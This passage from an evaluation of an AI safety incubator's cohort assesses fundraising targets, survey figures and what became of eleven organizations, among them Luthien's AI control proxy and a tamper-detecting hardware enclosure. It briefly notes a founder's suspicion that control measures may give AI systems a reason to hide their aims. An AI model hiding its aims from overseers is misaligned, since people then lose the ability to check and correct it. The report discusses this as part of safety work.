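In 2023, Catalyze had aimed for at least 30 percent of its organizations to raise more than $1 million each within a year, which would be at least four in a cohort of eleven. None of the sums above comes close to $1 million, though TamperSec and Netholabs may have raised more from investors than they have made public. In March 2026, Catalyze said on its program page, preserved by Longterm Wiki, that most of its roughly 15 organizations had raised "6 or 7 figures". That range starts at $100,000, so the claim could be true even if none of them had raised more than $1 million.

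## What the organizations did next and how much the program contributed

Five of the eleven organizations were developing ways to test or restrain AI systems, or to automate safety research. The others worked on hardware, brain research, research methods and people who work at AI companies. The table shows how Catalyze Impact described each organization in a March 2025 publication and what later became of the organization.

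| Organization | Work in March 2025 | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | Models how AI agents could cause harm and tests the safeguards | Not established |
| Luthien | Builds AI control software for everyday use | Company continues under a co-founder; the nonprofit does other research |
| Anchor Research | Tests whether AI agents keep to their goals over days or weeks | Not established |
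| Thibodeau's unnamed company | AI agents and tools for alignment researchers | Merged into Coordinal Research in 2025 |
| Lyra Research | AI agents that carry out safety research | Became Coordinal Research, which wound down |
| TamperSec | Tamper-detecting enclosure for AI hardware | Not established |
| Netholabs | Records mouse brains to build models of whole brains | Not established |
| More Light | Legal and security help for insiders at AI companies | Not established |
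| AI Leadership Collective | Fellowships for AI company employees who want safer practices | Apparently moved to AI safety communications in 2025; not established since |
| Live Theory | Research methods and tools that AI adapts to each context | Not established |
| Aintelope | Simulated agents with brain-like mechanisms | Not established |

The eight organizations whose status is unknown may well be active. Founders have a reason to write publicly when they end a project that donors paid for, and less reason when they are busy running one. Jai Dhyani of Luthien and Ronak Mehta of Coordinal Research both published post-mortems, so the best-documented cases are ones where a founder gave up, which may make the cohort look worse than it was.

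Most of the other organizations had set goals in March 2025 that can now be checked. Wiser Human wanted a repeatable method for assessing how AI agents could cause a catastrophe, and demonstrations that would convince senior risk managers. Netholabs planned a tenfold expansion of the arenas where it observes mice and the release of its first datasets. Aintelope planned two or three papers by the end of 2025, and Anchor Research was extending an early version of its tests. More Light was already protecting someone in a dispute with a leading AI company. It defined success as no more harm to insiders and legal pressure that leads to real change, which is harder to check.

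The AI Leadership Collective seems to have changed direction within months. It had planned a pilot fellowship for 25 employees of leading AI companies, starting with a three-day retreat. In Catalyze's closing report on Manifund, co-founder Cecilia Callas instead described an AI safety communications project, without explaining the change. She called Catalyze's program "completely transformational" for a career in AI safety. Effects on careers can outlast an organization, but Catalyze had set no target for them.

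### Luthien

Of the eleven, Luthien best fits the usual picture of an organization produced by an incubator. Dhyani, an experienced machine learning engineer, had no organization when he joined the program and had a nonprofit by the end. In Catalyze Impact's closing report, he credited the program with "the structure, information, and connections I needed to make Luthien a reality". Within three months of the program's end, he had enough funding for more than a year.

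Luthien's main product was Luthien Proxy, free software that sits between an application and the AI model it uses and can check or change what passes between them. Dhyani wanted developers to use it against everyday problems, such as coding assistants that ignore instructions. He hoped this experience would make AI companies more likely to use control methods, and use them well, once they had more dangerous systems.

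In early 2026, Dhyani and his co-founder Scott Wofford set up a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. They had joined Seldon Lab, a San Francisco program that required a for-profit structure, and Luthien also complained that grants moved more slowly than the market. The new company's charter allowed an outside body to elect a director to guard its mission, but the founders put off filling the seat. They protected the mission mainly by keeping control through shares with seven times the usual votes.

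By mid-2026 Luthien Proxy was ready for use with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and Dhyani had decided to leave the project. In his post-mortem, he wrote that coding tools had gained their own controls and that AI companies were building monitoring and other safeguards themselves. Most of the daily work on Luthien Proxy went into compatibility problems, and AI providers had begun to restrict the kind of access it relied on. Dhyani considered the wide use of control methods one of the best reasons for the project to fail. He had also become more skeptical of AI control itself, because he suspected that it can give AI systems a reason to hide their aims.

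Wofford now runs the company, which still maintains the software. Dhyani went back to the nonprofit and started a research project there with Crystal Stellwagen, a software engineer and his partner. Separatrix's *Creating conditions for cooperative strategies to dominate adversarial ones among near-future AIs* describes the project's aim as giving AI systems good reasons to cooperate with people. One of its first subjects is whether researchers can test AI systems without deceiving them. The project started with about $30,000 left over from Luthien and published its first quarterly report at the end of August 2026. Dhyani wrote that much of the first two months had gone into logistics.

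One organization from the cohort has become two, Luthien and Separatrix. Separatrix's agenda came largely out of Dhyani's experience with Luthien, so if the program made Luthien possible, it deserves some credit for both.

### Coordinal Research

Catalyze contributed to Coordinal Research mainly by bringing Jacques Thibodeau and Mehta together. Thibodeau had already worked on automating alignment research before the program, so he would probably have continued without Catalyze. Mehta came to the subject while applying, and wrote in the closing report, "I cannot imagine a scenario where Coordinal would exist without Catalyze."

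Before the merger, Mehta's Lyra Research wanted hundreds of AI agents working on safety problems within three months, and Thibodeau expected more than 99 percent of his company's employees to be AIs. According to Coordinal Research's funding proposal, a reasonably sized research task cost about $100 in computing, and its system could already search the literature, write software, evaluate experiments and report on the results.

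The program's part in their first funding is less clear than Catalyze's figures suggest. In the post-mortem on Coordinal Research, Mehta recalled that one funder had turned both founders down during the program, which had provided the meeting and prepared them for the pitch. A contact from a co-working space reintroduced them to the funder in April 2025, and Mehta spent about three hours on an email that changed the funder's mind. With some help from others, this led to a $125,000 investment, which presumably included the $110,000 that Catalyze credited to its circle.

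Over the summer they ran workshops for MATS and built separate prototypes, and in September they joined another accelerator, 50/50. They split up in October. Mehta started again with a new co-founder in November, parted from him in late January 2026, then made a final attempt alone. Part of that attempt went well. The average score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks for AI systems, rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, using about $30,000 of computing. A score of 1 matches the benchmark's reference solution.

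The other part was an app for any researcher, but a friend who tried it could not work out the interface. Mehta was burned out by then and decided to stop unless someone funded the work. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, turned down a $1 million budget in April because the team lacked research experience. Coordinal Research still exists on paper, and Mehta may return to the code.

Mehta found that $125,000, after computing and contractor costs, could not pay two people in the Bay Area for more than six months. Mehta suspected that small grants can do net harm by keeping founders going without enough money to do the work, and wanted 6 to 12 months at a time without having to think about fundraising. The possible harm from small grants is awkward for an incubator, since a first small grant counts as a success in its statistics even when it only delays an organization's closure.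 Mehta also admitted mistakes that better funding would not have fixed, such as hardly showing the work to anyone and putting off the benchmark experiments for too long.

### TamperSec

Jonathan Happel had been working full-time on TamperSec for about two months when Phase 1 began. TamperSec's enclosure fits existing servers and detects nanometer-scale changes to the hardware. If someone tampers with the hardware, the enclosure deletes a secret key, and the hardware can no longer prove that it is intact. Governments could use such hardware to check whether others are keeping to an agreement on AI.

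The company also had substantial funding from elsewhere. In the second half of 2024, four recommenders evaluated projects of this kind for Jaan Tallinn and two other funders. They recommended $461,000 for TamperSec, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). That is more than the total Catalyze later credited to its donor circle for Luthien, Coordinal Research and Wiser Human.

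By March 2025, TamperSec had built two versions of its hardware and hoped to have a product ready for market that year. On LessWrong, a user called jonathan h, presumably Happel, advertised jobs for two engineers and a business development lead, with applications due 16 March. TamperSec named Catalyze as one of four backers, but neither organization has said what the program changed. The program may have given Happel useful advice and contacts, or helped him get a little further than he would have alone.

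A commenter on Catalyze's March announcement called TamperSec's work the most important technical contribution anyone could currently make to AI governance. If that is right, the program may have contributed relatively little to the most valuable organization in the cohort. TamperSec existed before the program, as did Aintelope and probably Netholabs. Catalyze's count of eleven incubated organizations does not distinguish these three from Luthien and Coordinal Research, but a donor deciding whether to fund another cohort would want to know the difference.

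### What participants reported

Participants surveyed by Catalyze estimated that the program had sped up founding their organizations by about 11 months on average. At the end of Phase 1, 66 percent said their time in the program had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, and 85 percent said so after Phase 2.

Catalyze has not published the exact questions or the number of people who answered. With normal rounding, 66 percent requires at least 29 respondents, more than the 20 participants in the 2023 plan, so the figure is probably two thirds rounded down, for example 12 people out of 18.

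The groups surveyed after Phase 1 and Phase 2 were different, because participants and Catalyze had both decided who would continue. People who got little out of Phase 1 had the most reason to leave. The higher figure after Phase 2 could therefore reflect who stayed, rather than time in London being more useful than time online. If 12 of 18 people were enthusiastic after Phase 1 and four of the other six then left, the share would rise from 67 percent to 86 percent (12 of 14) without anyone changing their mind.

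The average of 11 months is also hard to interpret because it is unclear how Catalyze Impact counted any participants who said they would have founded nothing without the program. Catalyze's wording in its September 2025 hiring post suggests there were some. It wrote that the program "either enabled the founding of their organization" or sped up participants' progress by an average of 11 months. Leaving these people out of the average would omit the largest effects, while including them would mean putting a number of months on organizations that would never have existed. In such a small group, a few high estimates can also raise the average considerably. For example, eight answers of five months and two of three years average about 11 months.

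Participants were also comparing the program with what they imagined they would have done without it. Someone who had just left an unrelated job might easily rate three months with other founders as many times more valuable than the alternative, while someone with a research grant might not. A faster start also doesn't show that an organization was worth starting. Coordinal Research, for example, would presumably have counted as a large gain in any survey taken in early 2025.

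The testimonials in the closing report are more informative about what people found useful, though Catalyze chose which ones to publish. Francesca Gomez of Wiser Human valued candid feedback from mentors that she thought she couldn't have gotten elsewhere, and said the program had connected her to the AI safety community in London. Callas mentioned the advisers and being around other founders. Mehta found the accountability "extremely genuine", because everyone seriously considered how their organization could help. All three seem to have valued the people more than any particular teaching, which is encouraging because the program had dropped much of its planned curriculum.

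### The targets of 2023

Catalyze's 2023 plan set several targets besides the one for co-founders. No public results show that any of them were met.

| Target | What is known | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least 8 suitable researchers and 8 suitable entrepreneurs take part | No breakdown of participants | Unknown |
| At least 30% of organizations each raise over $1 million within a year | No organization has reported this much | Unknown, probably missed |
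| Good research within two years, such as four papers at leading machine learning conferences | No published count; the two years end in early 2027 | Unknown |
| More than 80% of graduates would recommend the program | No published figure | Unknown |
| Participants each make 20 new contacts on average | Praise for networking, but no count | Unknown |

The funding target was probably out of reach. After the merger there were ten organizations, so three would have had to raise more than $1 million each. In March 2025, only TamperSec was asking for that much, while Netholabs gave no figure. Even if both raised that much, a third organization would have had to raise more than it asked for.

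The target for papers suited the technical research groups that Catalyze originally wanted to incubate. It does not suit an organization that builds hardware or protects whistleblowers, and even Luthien mainly produced software. The other organizations could still publish four papers, but those would be a poor measure of the cohort as a whole.

The 85 percent from the survey does not show that the program met its target for recommendations, because participants can value their own time in a program and still think it would not suit most people they know. Catalyze also treated 80 percent of graduates recommending the program as equivalent to an average score above 8, but a few very low scores could pull down the average even if nearly everyone else recommended it. The number of contacts should have been the easiest target to check. Catalyze had defined a contact as someone in AI safety whom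 a participant would feel comfortable asking for a favor, so one question at the end of Phase 2 would have been enough.

### The counterfactual

None of these targets measures what difference the program made. An organization that raises $1 million and publishes four papers might have done so without the program.

The program made a difference through an organization only if the organization would have been weaker, started later or never existed without it, and if nobody else would have done the same work as well or as soon. The best evidence for the first condition comes from the founders of Luthien and Coordinal Research, who said it was true of their organizations. But both founders came to doubt the second. Mehta saw Claude Code overtake one early tool and absorb most of the functions of another, and concluded that AI companies and large software projects usually build such tools faster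 than a small outside organization can. Dhyani doubted that Luthien could still add much beyond what the AI companies would do themselves.

TamperSec is roughly the reverse. It existed without Catalyze, but it described its field as largely unexplored, with "no traction outside our organization". This may be an overstatement, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed eight other grants in the same round, worth about $3.6 million in total, for research on hardware that can help verify agreements on AI. One was for a project on security layers. Other groups were at least working on related problems, though perhaps not on the same kind of enclosure.

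The program also took up the time of founders who might have done more good elsewhere, a risk Catalyze had rated as medium in 2023. Mehta had left a machine learning job that did little for safety, so the field lost little from that move. However, Mehta estimated that the work on Coordinal would have cost close to $1 million a year at industry rates, and wondered whether independent funding without an organization would have been better. Thibodeau was already doing alignment research and would probably have done more of it otherwise.

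Catalyze could learn more by following up with applicants it narrowly rejected. It had more than 200 applicants for a small number of places, so some of those it rejected were probably hard to distinguish from those it admitted. A year later, it could ask both groups whether they had founded anything, whether it still existed, and what they were working on if not. The groups would not be identical, and rejection might itself discourage some people from founding, but the comparison would still be better evidence than asking participants what they would have done without the program. Catalyze could also ask every applicant, before announcing its decisions, what they would do if rejected.
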